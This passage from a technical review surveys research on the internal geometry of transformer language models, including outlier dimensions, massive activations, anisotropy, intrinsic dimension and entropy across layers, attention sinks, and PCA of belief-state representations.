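In each transformer, one to three of the 768 coordinates therefore account for most of the cone. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The last column of the table shows that these coordinates also determine which pairs of tokens look similar. In BERT's layer 11, removing them changes the pattern of similarity almost completely.

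In real models, large values are concentrated in particular coordinates of the residual stream. This may be surprising, because a rotation of the whole stream could spread them over many coordinates and need not affect the model's behaviour. One reason for the concentration is that the normalisation at the end of each BERT layer multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor, so it treats individual coordinates differently.

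The dominant coordinates responded mainly to position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not those that most affected the model's predictions. This mismatch was extreme in XLNet and GPT-2 and milder in BERT.

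Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that activations form separate clusters and are isotropic within them. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, divided the activations into clusters and centred each one. This made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai et al. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the results disagree because Cai et al. measured isotropy by cosine similarity. This is plausible, since centring a cluster brings its average cosine close to 0 almost regardless of its shape.

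### Disabling outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for the same coordinates in the weights. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its scaling factor and bias in a layer's final normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the average, in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two of these outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. The researchers disabled them by setting their scaling factors and biases to zero in all 12 layers, which changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

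Disabling two specific coordinates raised BERT's loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random ones raised it only to 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. In versions of BERT already fine-tuned for particular tasks, performance fell by 27.9 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and by 44.1 points on rating sentence similarity. Disabling the two coordinates before fine-tuning reduced performance by only 1.4 and 1.6 points, which shows that the model can learn to work without them even though it depends on them once trained.

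These results seem to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that dominant coordinates had little effect on GPT-2 and XLNet, but the interventions were quite different. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate in every layer at once, while Timkey and van Schijndel changed single layers near the output, where there is little computation left to disrupt.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the damage caused by disabling outlier dimensions. Over five fine-tuning runs, disabling both of BERT's outlier dimensions reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%. They also found that the size of the activations in these dimensions correlated far more strongly with the token's frequency in the training data than it did in random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle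 layers, where disabling it also did the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling it did more harm to word prediction in the late layers.

Without its outlier dimensions, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom. Many of its attention heads also stopped attending mostly to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input.

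The link with frequency is a correlation, and the evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in transformers trained on proteins or speech, which they attribute to the small vocabularies of these models. But they found outliers in an image transformer, where word frequency can't be the cause. Disabling two coordinates in that model cut its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

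### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions have large values for many tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described individual values that are more extreme and much rarer. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median size in its layer. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values in that layer were massive.

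Massive activations always appear in the same few coordinates of a given model, and on particular tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token of the text, whatever it is. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur on the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral on words such as "and" and "of". They emerge suddenly in an early layer (the second in LLaMA2-7B), stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers. They also differ from outlier dimensions. Using an established definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained the massive activations.

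They then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear:

| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average value | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Setting the values to zero ruins the model, but fixing them at their average has almost no effect. The model therefore needs these values to be large, but doesn't need their small variations from one text to another. Kovaleva and colleagues only set coordinates to zero, so their method can't show whether a coordinate carries information about the text or is a constant that the network relies on.

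Sun and colleagues think massive activations help control attention. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, and in the layers after massive activations appear, most of this weight goes to the tokens that have them. Those tokens contribute almost the same vector to every position, so they act as a constant added to the output.

### How one token dominates a covariance matrix

The variance that a massive activation adds depends on how large it is and on the share of tokens that have it. Suppose a share $q$ of the tokens is displaced by a distance $c$ in a fixed direction, and the other tokens are centred elsewhere. The displacement adds

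$$q(1-q)\,c^2$$

to the variance along that direction. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations on the first token average about -1,278 and -788, which together make a displacement of about 1,500. The median size of the layer's values is about 0.4, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.35 per coordinate if the values follow a bell curve. Assume for simplicity that this ordinary variance is the same in all 5,120 directions, for a total of 1,792.

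With sequences of 128 tokens, $q$ is 1/128 and the displacement adds about 17,400 to the total variance. The first principal component then accounts for 91% of that total.

| Tokens included | Share of the first component | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in sequences of 128 | 91% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| All, in sequences of 512 | 71% | 2.0 | 22 |
| All, in sequences of 4,096 | 23% | 18 | 1,190 |
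| All except first tokens | 0.02% | 5,120 | 5,120 |

The ordinary tokens are the same in every row, so two studies of one model could report very different spectra just because they used sequences of different lengths. The variance of real activations is far from evenly spread across directions, so removing the first tokens would raise their participation ratio by much less than in this example.

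Centring doesn't solve the problem, because with sequences of 128 tokens, the first tokens shift the mean by only about 12 and are still 1,500 away from the others. The first component then holds 91% of the variance but mainly shows whether a token is the first in its sequence, which is very little information. The model still can't work without the values that create this component. Massive activations may also contribute to the mid-depth dip in entropy that later studies report.

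### Massive activations in newer models

The cosine similarities above come from models released in 2018 and 2019, and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, so these figures may not hold for current models. The phenomenon has persisted, however. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes reports that activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest value a common 16-bit number format can hold. The values reportedly became infinite, which caused failures in running and fine-tuning the model.

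Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call massive activations pervasive and trace them to a single coordinate. In each model, the value of one fixed coordinate in the input to a particular feed-forward layer determines whether they appear. Feed-forward layers in Llama-style models compute

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

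where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If one coordinate of the input $x$ becomes very large, both factors can grow in proportion to it, so their product grows with its square. Mao and colleagues show that the output then approaches a mixture of a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, and these columns already have the shape of massive activations. This helps to explain why Sun and colleagues saw the values appear within a single layer instead of building up gradually.

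### Proposed causes

An early explanation starts with rare words. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation $h$ with an output vector $w_k$ for that token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$, and training adjusts each output vector along

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (y_k - p_k)\,h$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A common token is often correct, and its vector then moves towards the activation. A token that hardly ever occurs is almost always wrong, so its vector keeps moving away from the average activation. Rare tokens therefore all drift in a similar direction.

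Gao and colleagues developed this account in 2019. According to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021), Gao and colleagues put much of the blame on weight tying, which uses one table for both input embeddings and output vectors. With weight tying, the drift also affects the vectors that enter the network.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which have small vocabularies and few rare tokens. All of these models had high average cosines in at least one layer, although the averages should have been much lower if rare tokens were the only cause. The models that both read and predicted characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values than the others. The average cosine was also at least 0.2 in every layer of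 every speech transformer they tested.

Godey and colleagues proposed that self-attention itself favours a common offset. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Larger offsets also made attention sharper, meaning that it concentrated on fewer tokens. They then found that as attention grew sharper during BERT's training, the average query and the average key, the vectors that attention compares, came to point in similar or opposite directions. This suggests that training creates the offset because sharp attention is useful, but they did not test this by preventing the offset in a trained model.

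Two of the image transformers had low average cosines in all their layers, so "inherent" is too strong a word for these results. The study also concerns the common offset rather than the spectrum. Godey and colleagues report that in some models the average cosine did not correlate with the length of the mean activation, and they interpret this as anisotropy without a shared drift. But a high average cosine always requires the vectors, once scaled to unit length, to share a direction. The correlation can be missing because the length of the mean depends on each layer's overall scale, which does not affect cosine similarity.

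The evidence that attention is responsible is stronger for massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 whose attention heads had an extra learned key and value, which let a head add a constant without using a token from the text. These models performed as well as the standard one and did not develop massive activations. The experiment tested the proposed cause directly, but only in a small GPT-2. Rare tokens may still explain some of the common offset.

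### Whether anisotropy harms a model

The evidence from Mu and Viswanath and from Timkey and van Schijndel supports the claim that a few large directions make cosine similarity a poor measure of meaning. This claim is narrower than the assumption, made in many papers, that anisotropy wastes dimensions and should be reduced. A network does not have to compare activations by cosine similarity, so it may still use anisotropic activations well.

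Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested how isotropy affects performance. While fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, they added a term to the loss that pushed a version of IsoScore either up or down. Performance tended to fall when they increased isotropy and improve when they decreased it. The models with reduced isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons (counting only the main score for question answering), though never by more than about 1.2 points. Some of this gain may come from extra tuning, since they also searched over the strength of the new term. The trend across different strengths is better evidence, but it was weak for ALBERT on two tasks.

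They also tested an older method, which penalises high average cosine similarity. It moved the mean of the activations but left the variance very uneven, with scores of 0.004 to 0.007 in the last layer. At a width of 768, these scores correspond to participation ratios of only about 4 to 6. This casts doubt on earlier claims that the penalty improves models by making them isotropic.

Isotropy may hurt linear classification for a geometric reason. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) point out that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters, which puts it in conflict with linear classification. For example, take two equally large classes in 100 dimensions, each with variance 1 in every direction. If their centres coincide, the participation ratio is 100 and no classifier can separate the classes by their means or variances. If the centres are 20 apart,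 the classes are easy to separate, but the variance along the direction between them rises to 101 and the participation ratio falls to 3.9.

So a low participation ratio is not a defect in itself. Rudman and Eickhoff caution that their results apply only to fine-tuning, and leave open whether encouraging isotropy throughout pretraining would help. Very large values do cause practical problems, such as Gemma 3's numerical failures. They also make quantisation (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory) harder.

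### Measuring a spectrum with outliers

Researchers can't avoid these effects by choosing a different summary of the spectrum, but they can decide which tokens and coordinates to include.

Centring should be the default, because it removes the offset that the activations share. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean also brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements in most models. Centring did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very high variance.

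Dropping the first token of every sequence removes the massive activations in models such as LLaMA2-13B, but not in all models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has them on the special start-of-text token if the input begins with one, and otherwise on the first full stop. It is safer to find the affected tokens by the size of their activations, for example with Sun and colleagues' definition, and to state how many were removed.

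Another option is to measure activations after normalisation, which makes all tokens' vectors similar in length. In the example above, with sequences of 128 tokens, this would reduce the first tokens' share of the variance from 91% to less than 1%. The result describes the input to the next attention or feed-forward layer, not the residual stream itself.

Standardising means centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation. It was the most successful of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared, and it improved agreement with human judgements in nearly all layers. However, it changes the spectrum by replacing the covariance matrix with a correlation matrix, whose eigenvalues are not the variances of the original activations and would change if the activations were rotated before standardising. Tokens with massive activations should be removed before standardising,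 because they otherwise determine the standard deviations of the coordinates where those activations occur, and the differences among ordinary tokens in those coordinates shrink to almost nothing.

None of these corrections gives a uniquely correct spectrum, so it is most informative to report results with and without the outliers, along with the sequence length. If removing one token in 128 raises the participation ratio from 1.2 to several hundred, the first number describes that token and the second describes the rest of the text.

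## How the spectrum changes from layer to layer, 2021-2026

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, but how activations spread across its dimensions changes with depth. Published measurements seem to contradict each other, since activations use the most dimensions in the middle of the network by one measure and the fewest there by another. Theory suggests a third pattern, a steady loss of dimensions with depth, because attention tends to make tokens more alike.

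### Rank collapse in attention-only networks

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. Averages lie closer together than the points that went into them, so repeated averaging should make the tokens of a text increasingly similar. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that this happens extremely fast in a network with only attention layers.

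Take the matrix of token vectors for one text, subtract from every row the single vector that best fits them all, and let $r$ be the size of what is left. For $L$ layers with one head each, the theorem is

$$r_L \leq \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L}$$

Here $r_0$ is the value for the input, $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices, and $d_{qk}$ is the width of the queries and keys. If the factor in brackets is 1 and $r_0$ is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

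The cube arises because attention weights depend on the tokens. If every token had the same attention weights, all would receive the same average and become identical after one layer. Two tokens' weights differ only through products of two deviations, one from the query and one from the key. The weights then average the deviations, which adds a third factor. So the more alike the tokens are, the faster the next layer makes them identical.

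Dong and colleagues call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. It is more extreme than anisotropy, because centring identical token vectors leaves no variance. The theorem guarantees collapse only when the weights are small enough, but the researchers observed it much more widely in experiments.

Complete transformers avoid this mainly through skip connections, the additions that create the residual stream. These make the output a sum over paths that go through attention at some layers and bypass the others. The path that bypasses every layer delivers the input unchanged, so differences between tokens can persist at any depth. Whether they do depends on the weights, and Dong and colleagues proved only that the differences do not shrink for infinitely many settings of those weights.

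Feed-forward layers also help, because they can magnify the differences between tokens, but in the theorem they only slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, since rescaling a matrix can't raise its rank. This conclusion has not held up well. A 2024 analysis, cited in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), found that normalisation can prevent the loss of rank.

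Dong and colleagues tested the theory on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the token vectors rapidly became identical in all three models, even with the feed-forward layers in place. They caution that this understates the value of the feed-forward layers, because the inputs to those layers were unlike any in training.

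The theorem explains why a transformer needs skip connections, but researchers have to measure how many dimensions a complete model uses at each layer.

### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

Effective rank and the participation ratio count straight directions, so they can overstate the complexity of a curved cloud of points. For example, if the points lie along a thin wire that winds through 100 dimensions, the variance may be spread over all 100 directions. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is still 1, because one number is enough to locate a point on the wire.

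A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If points are about equally dense throughout a small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that it lies within $1/x$ of that radius is $x^{-d}$, so

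$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

The most likely value of $d$, given $N$ points, is then

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_{i2}/r_{i1}\right)}$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first. In 20 dimensions the difference is only 3.5%.

The estimated dimension depends on scale. Noise makes it too high over very short distances, and the curvature of the surface distorts it over long ones. A generalised version called GRIDE compares the distance from a point to its $2k$th nearest neighbour with the distance to its $k$th, and researchers look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate stays stable.

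### A peak in intrinsic dimension

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in transformers trained on proteins and images, averaging the token vectors of each input into one. In the ESM-2 protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension rose early to about 20, 25 and 32 respectively. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers, before rising again at the end. The image models had similar peaks, but their intrinsic dimension fell only to about 22, and the two larger models had a second, shallower peak.

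The models also rearranged their inputs most at the peak. About half of a protein's nearest neighbours changed from one layer to the next in the first 40% of the network, compared with fewer than 10% on the low plateau of the larger models.

For language, the main evidence is Cheng, Doimo and colleagues' *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). They studied OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. From three collections of text they drew samples of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, and kept only the last token's vector. Using GRIDE, they found intrinsic dimensions in the tens at most. In four of the models, the main peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five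 also had a second, usually smaller peak near the last layer.

The peak in intrinsic dimension depends on both training and meaningful text. Untrained models had no peak, and when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. In the two models they rechecked, sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results to sequences of 20.

They also tested whether sequences close together at one layer are close at another. For each sequence, they found its nearest neighbour at layer $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance at layer $B$. The average rank, scaled so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none, was highest between the peak layers and the first layer. Neighbours at the peak layers are therefore often far apart at the first layer, which suggests that the model no longer groups sequences by their surface form.

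The two studies disagree about where abstract content first appears. Valeriani and colleagues place it in the valley after the peak, where the intrinsic dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues place it at the peak, which is roughly where layers go from doing poorly on tests of syntax and meaning to doing fairly well. Cheng and colleagues' view has better support for language models, since they describe the earlier evidence on text as a preliminary analysis of one model and one dataset.

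### A dip in entropy

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found the opposite pattern with a different measure. They took the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and computed the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $Z^{\top}Z$. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank, except that the formula doesn't include centring. (One of their theorems puts the singular-value version of effective rank below this number. The inequality should run the other way, as the values of 3.58 and 2.56 for the four-share example show, but their measurements do not depend on it.)

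On Wikipedia text, the entropy of Pythia 410M dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia.

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. As further evidence, they note that an image transformer trained to predict image patches in order has the dip, while four trained in other ways do not. But Mamba is autoregressive too, so this kind of training can't be enough to produce the dip.

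They also measured entropy at several points inside each block. It fell markedly after the block's output was added to the residual stream, but the outputs were only mildly compressed before the addition. They interpret this as residual connections filtering out noise. A massive activation at the first token would be a simpler explanation, because it stays in the residual stream once a layer has added it but is absent from most layers' individual outputs.

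### Comparing the peak with the dip

The peak and the dip occur in overlapping layers, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Peak (Cheng and colleagues) | Dip (Skean and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the cloud | The last token of 10,000 sequences | Every token of one prompt |
| Kind of dimension | Curved, from nearest neighbours | Linear, from eigenvalues |
| First token | Left out | Included |
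| Effect of one very distant point | Almost none | Can decide the result |

The first difference alone would allow both results to be true, because variation among the tokens of a single text can shrink while variation between texts grows.

The intrinsic dimension of hidden states, which allows for curvature, can also change independently of their linear dimension. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that in models working through reasoning problems, the intrinsic dimension was about 20 to 25 regardless of subject or model size, while the global (linear) dimension varied widely.

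The treatment of the first token can have the largest effect. In the simplified LLaMA2-13B example, including the first tokens of 128-token sequences cut the effective rank from 5,120 to 3.0. In a prompt of that length, such a token would raise the TwoNN estimate by less than 1%, because it is almost equally far from its two nearest neighbours and so adds almost nothing to the sum of logarithms.

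### Massive activations as the cause of the dip

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a limit on the entropy when the first token has a massive activation, and tested it on real models. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of the uncentred matrix is at least as large as the sum of squared projections onto any direction we choose. Choosing the first token's own direction gives

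$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of $R$ that lies along that direction. With $c = M/R$, the share of the first component is then

$$p_1 \geq \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

If the first token's squared length is nine times the total for all the others, the first component's share of the sum, $p_1$, is at least 90% even when $\alpha$ is zero. A high $p_1$ puts an upper limit on the entropy. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy almost equalled the limit calculated from the theorem, so the first token accounts for nearly all of the compression there.

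Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then ran six models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. In an early layer, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and entropy dropped. The layer-to-layer changes in vector length and entropy had a correlation of about -0.9. Many attention heads also began to put much of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.58. Each model made the transition at its own fixed layer, regardless of the text. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grew, making the lengths more equal, and entropy recovered.

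The timing alone doesn't establish a cause, so they removed the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token and left everything else in place:

| Llama 3 8B, middle layers | Unchanged | Addition deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Heads with a sink on the first token | 85% to 100% | 0% |
| First token's length relative to others | Hundreds of times or more | At most twice |

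The paper gives the entropies in bits but plots them as normalised values, so their absolute size is uncertain. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up massive activations in more than one step. Removing one step reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

These experiments are also evidence against the dip being a mild form of rank collapse. The entropy rose without a sink, but if the dip were rank collapse it should have fallen, because heads without a sink would be expected to mix more information between tokens and make them more alike.

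However, the ablation changes the model, and Sun and colleagues had shown that setting massive activations to zero can ruin a model's predictions. Some of the increase in entropy could come from this damage. A cleaner test of the measurement would leave the model unchanged and compute the entropy of the matrix without the first token.

There are exceptions. In some models, attention sinks persisted after the compression had gone. Gemma 7B starts with a long vector for the first token and reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the others. OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models let every head attend to nothing, but they still have massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect this is because the option lets a head output nothing but doesn't let it add a constant vector, which the extra key and value in Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment made possible.

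The pattern may extend beyond language. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in Evo, a model trained on DNA, the first token became more dominant and the spectrum narrowed at layer 11. The evidence comes from one model, without an ablation.

### Compression and the usefulness of middle layers

Skean and colleagues were interested in entropy partly because middle layers are often the most useful. They tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which include classifying texts, grouping them by topic and rating the similarity of sentences. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The test somewhat favours the middle layers because it compares the best of many with one fixed layer. But chance has little effect on an average over 32 tasks,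 so the larger gains are probably real.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test on larger models and found that the best layers were between 25% and 75% of the way through, where compression is strongest. They propose that transformers first mix information between tokens, then compress it, and finally refine it into a prediction. On this view, compression helps with embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail. Predicting the next token also needs the later layers. When the researchers decoded predictions directly from each layer, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end.

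The evidence that compression itself is useful is weak. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, which lack Pythia's deep dip. If most of the dip comes from one token, it is weak evidence that the other tokens' vectors have lost detail. A simpler explanation for the middle layers' advantage, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layer is too specialised in the training task. The study of Evo recommends layer 10, just before compression begins, which also fits poorly with the idea that compression makes a layer useful.

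### Layers at similar depths in different models

If the profiles reflect a common way of processing text, layers at the same relative depth of different models should resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on 24 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from five developers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and kept the last token's vector at every layer. For each text they found the ten others with the highest cosine similarity, then counted how many of those ten any two layers had in common:

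$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{10\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,U_i^A \cap U_i^B\,\right|$$

Here $U_i^A$ is the set of ten nearest neighbours of text $i$ at layer $A$, and $N$ is the number of texts. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.05 neighbours out of ten.

For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Wolfram and Schein found the same pattern across the full set. When they plotted the similarity of every layer in one model to every layer in another, the highest values ran along the diagonal. They report that the effect was statistically significant for every pair of models.

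The correspondence is approximate. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. Wolfram and Schein describe the models as going through the same sequence of stages, stretched or squeezed. They did not include OPT, whose late peak in intrinsic dimension suggests that some models would fit this pattern less well.

Earlier comparisons with other scores often did not show this diagonal, possibly because CKA depends mostly on the largest components, whereas nearest neighbours depend on small distances within the cloud. A few large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity.

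The similarity between the models may also be superficial. At the earlier layers, many of the climbing text's neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which is easy to detect from the last few tokens. Wolfram and Schein found no such shared feature at the later layers and do not claim to know why the models agree. Similar training data is an obvious possible explanation, because all of these models were trained largely on web text.

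### Smooth paths through the layers

Another way to study depth is to plot one token's vector at every layer as a path. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this for three Llama chat models in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), using a method they call FlowLens. They collected the last token's vector from every layer for a set of questions, put all the vectors into one matrix, centred it and ran principal component analysis. Plotted on the first three components, the vectors formed smooth curves in order of depth. The researchers interpret this as a consistent geometric structure in how models develop their representations.

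They chose three components because TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of 2.98 for the whole matrix. That justification is doubtful because a curved three-dimensional surface can need many more than three straight directions. Pooling all the layers may also have lowered the estimate, since a vector's nearest neighbours can be the same question's vectors from the adjacent layers.

Principal component analysis also produces smooth curves from random motion. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that most of the variance of a long random walk in many dimensions falls in the first few components. The walk's projection onto these components is a Lissajous curve, a smooth curve formed by combining cosine waves. They studied how a network's parameters move during training, and found that the variances from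 a real image network resembled those of a random walk with drift. But the residual stream is also a running sum, with each layer adding a step.

For a long walk with independent steps of equal size, the position along component $k$ after a fraction $t$ of the walk is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t)$, and the component's share of the variance is

$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first three components therefore hold about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% together. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola with the points in order along it. The spectrum is steep and the points are ordered even though every step was random.

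The FlowLens plots suggest that each layer moves the vectors of all the questions in much the same way. If each vector took its own independent random walk through thousands of dimensions, the paths would go off in unrelated directions, and no common curve would appear. But the offset that activations share would be enough to produce a smooth common curve, even if that offset changed by a random step at each layer.

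Two checks could distinguish between these possibilities. One is to replace the average change at each layer with a random vector of the same length and see whether the curve looks different. The other is to subtract each layer's mean before the analysis, which removes the shared path and leaves only the differences between questions.

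## Whether principal components carry meaning, 2022-2026

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The ranking takes no account of what later layers do with that variation. Suppose a model computes a score from each activation by taking its dot product with a vector $w$. Over many tokens, the variance of the score is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \left(w^{\top} v_i\right)^2$$

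where $v_i$ is the $i$-th principal component and $\lambda_i$ is its variance. A component with variance 100 contributes only 0.01 if $w$ has a weight of 0.01 along it. A component with variance 1 contributes 1 if the weight is 1. The spectrum supplies the first factor and leaves the second unknown, so researchers have to test whether the large components matter.

### Belief states in small transformers

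PCA has worked best on small transformers trained on sequences from a known hidden process. Such a process has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state (or stays where it is), with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can work out how probable each one is. This list of probabilities is a belief state, and it contains everything the past tokens reveal about future ones. Bayes' rule updates it after each token $z$:

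$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief state, written as a row. The entry of $T^{(z)}$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that a process in state $s$ emits $z$ and moves to $s'$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. In one of their settings, an observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees token 0 updates them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This belief state becomes 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13 if the next token is also 0, or 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17 if it is 1.

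Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern that researchers can calculate without looking at any network. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 sequences and ran PCA on the final residual stream over all possible inputs. The leading components closely matched the predicted pattern.

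They found a different fractal between the attention layer and the feed-forward layer, which they could also predict. Attention processes earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't apply Bayes' rule one token at a time. According to their theory, it starts from equal probabilities for the hidden states and adds the correction that each token would justify alone, with older tokens counting less. After the tokens 0 and 1, this gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13 instead of the correct 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The feed-forward layer then corrects this approximate pattern. The theory matched the intermediate activations well when tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, and less well outside that range.

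The individual components still have no meaning of their own here. Mess3 is symmetric across its three states, so the belief states vary equally in every direction within the triangle's plane, and PCA's choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary. Piotrowski and colleagues sometimes rotated the axes slightly to line them up with the theory. PCA recovered the plane, and they could interpret it because they knew which pattern to expect.

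### Several processes at once

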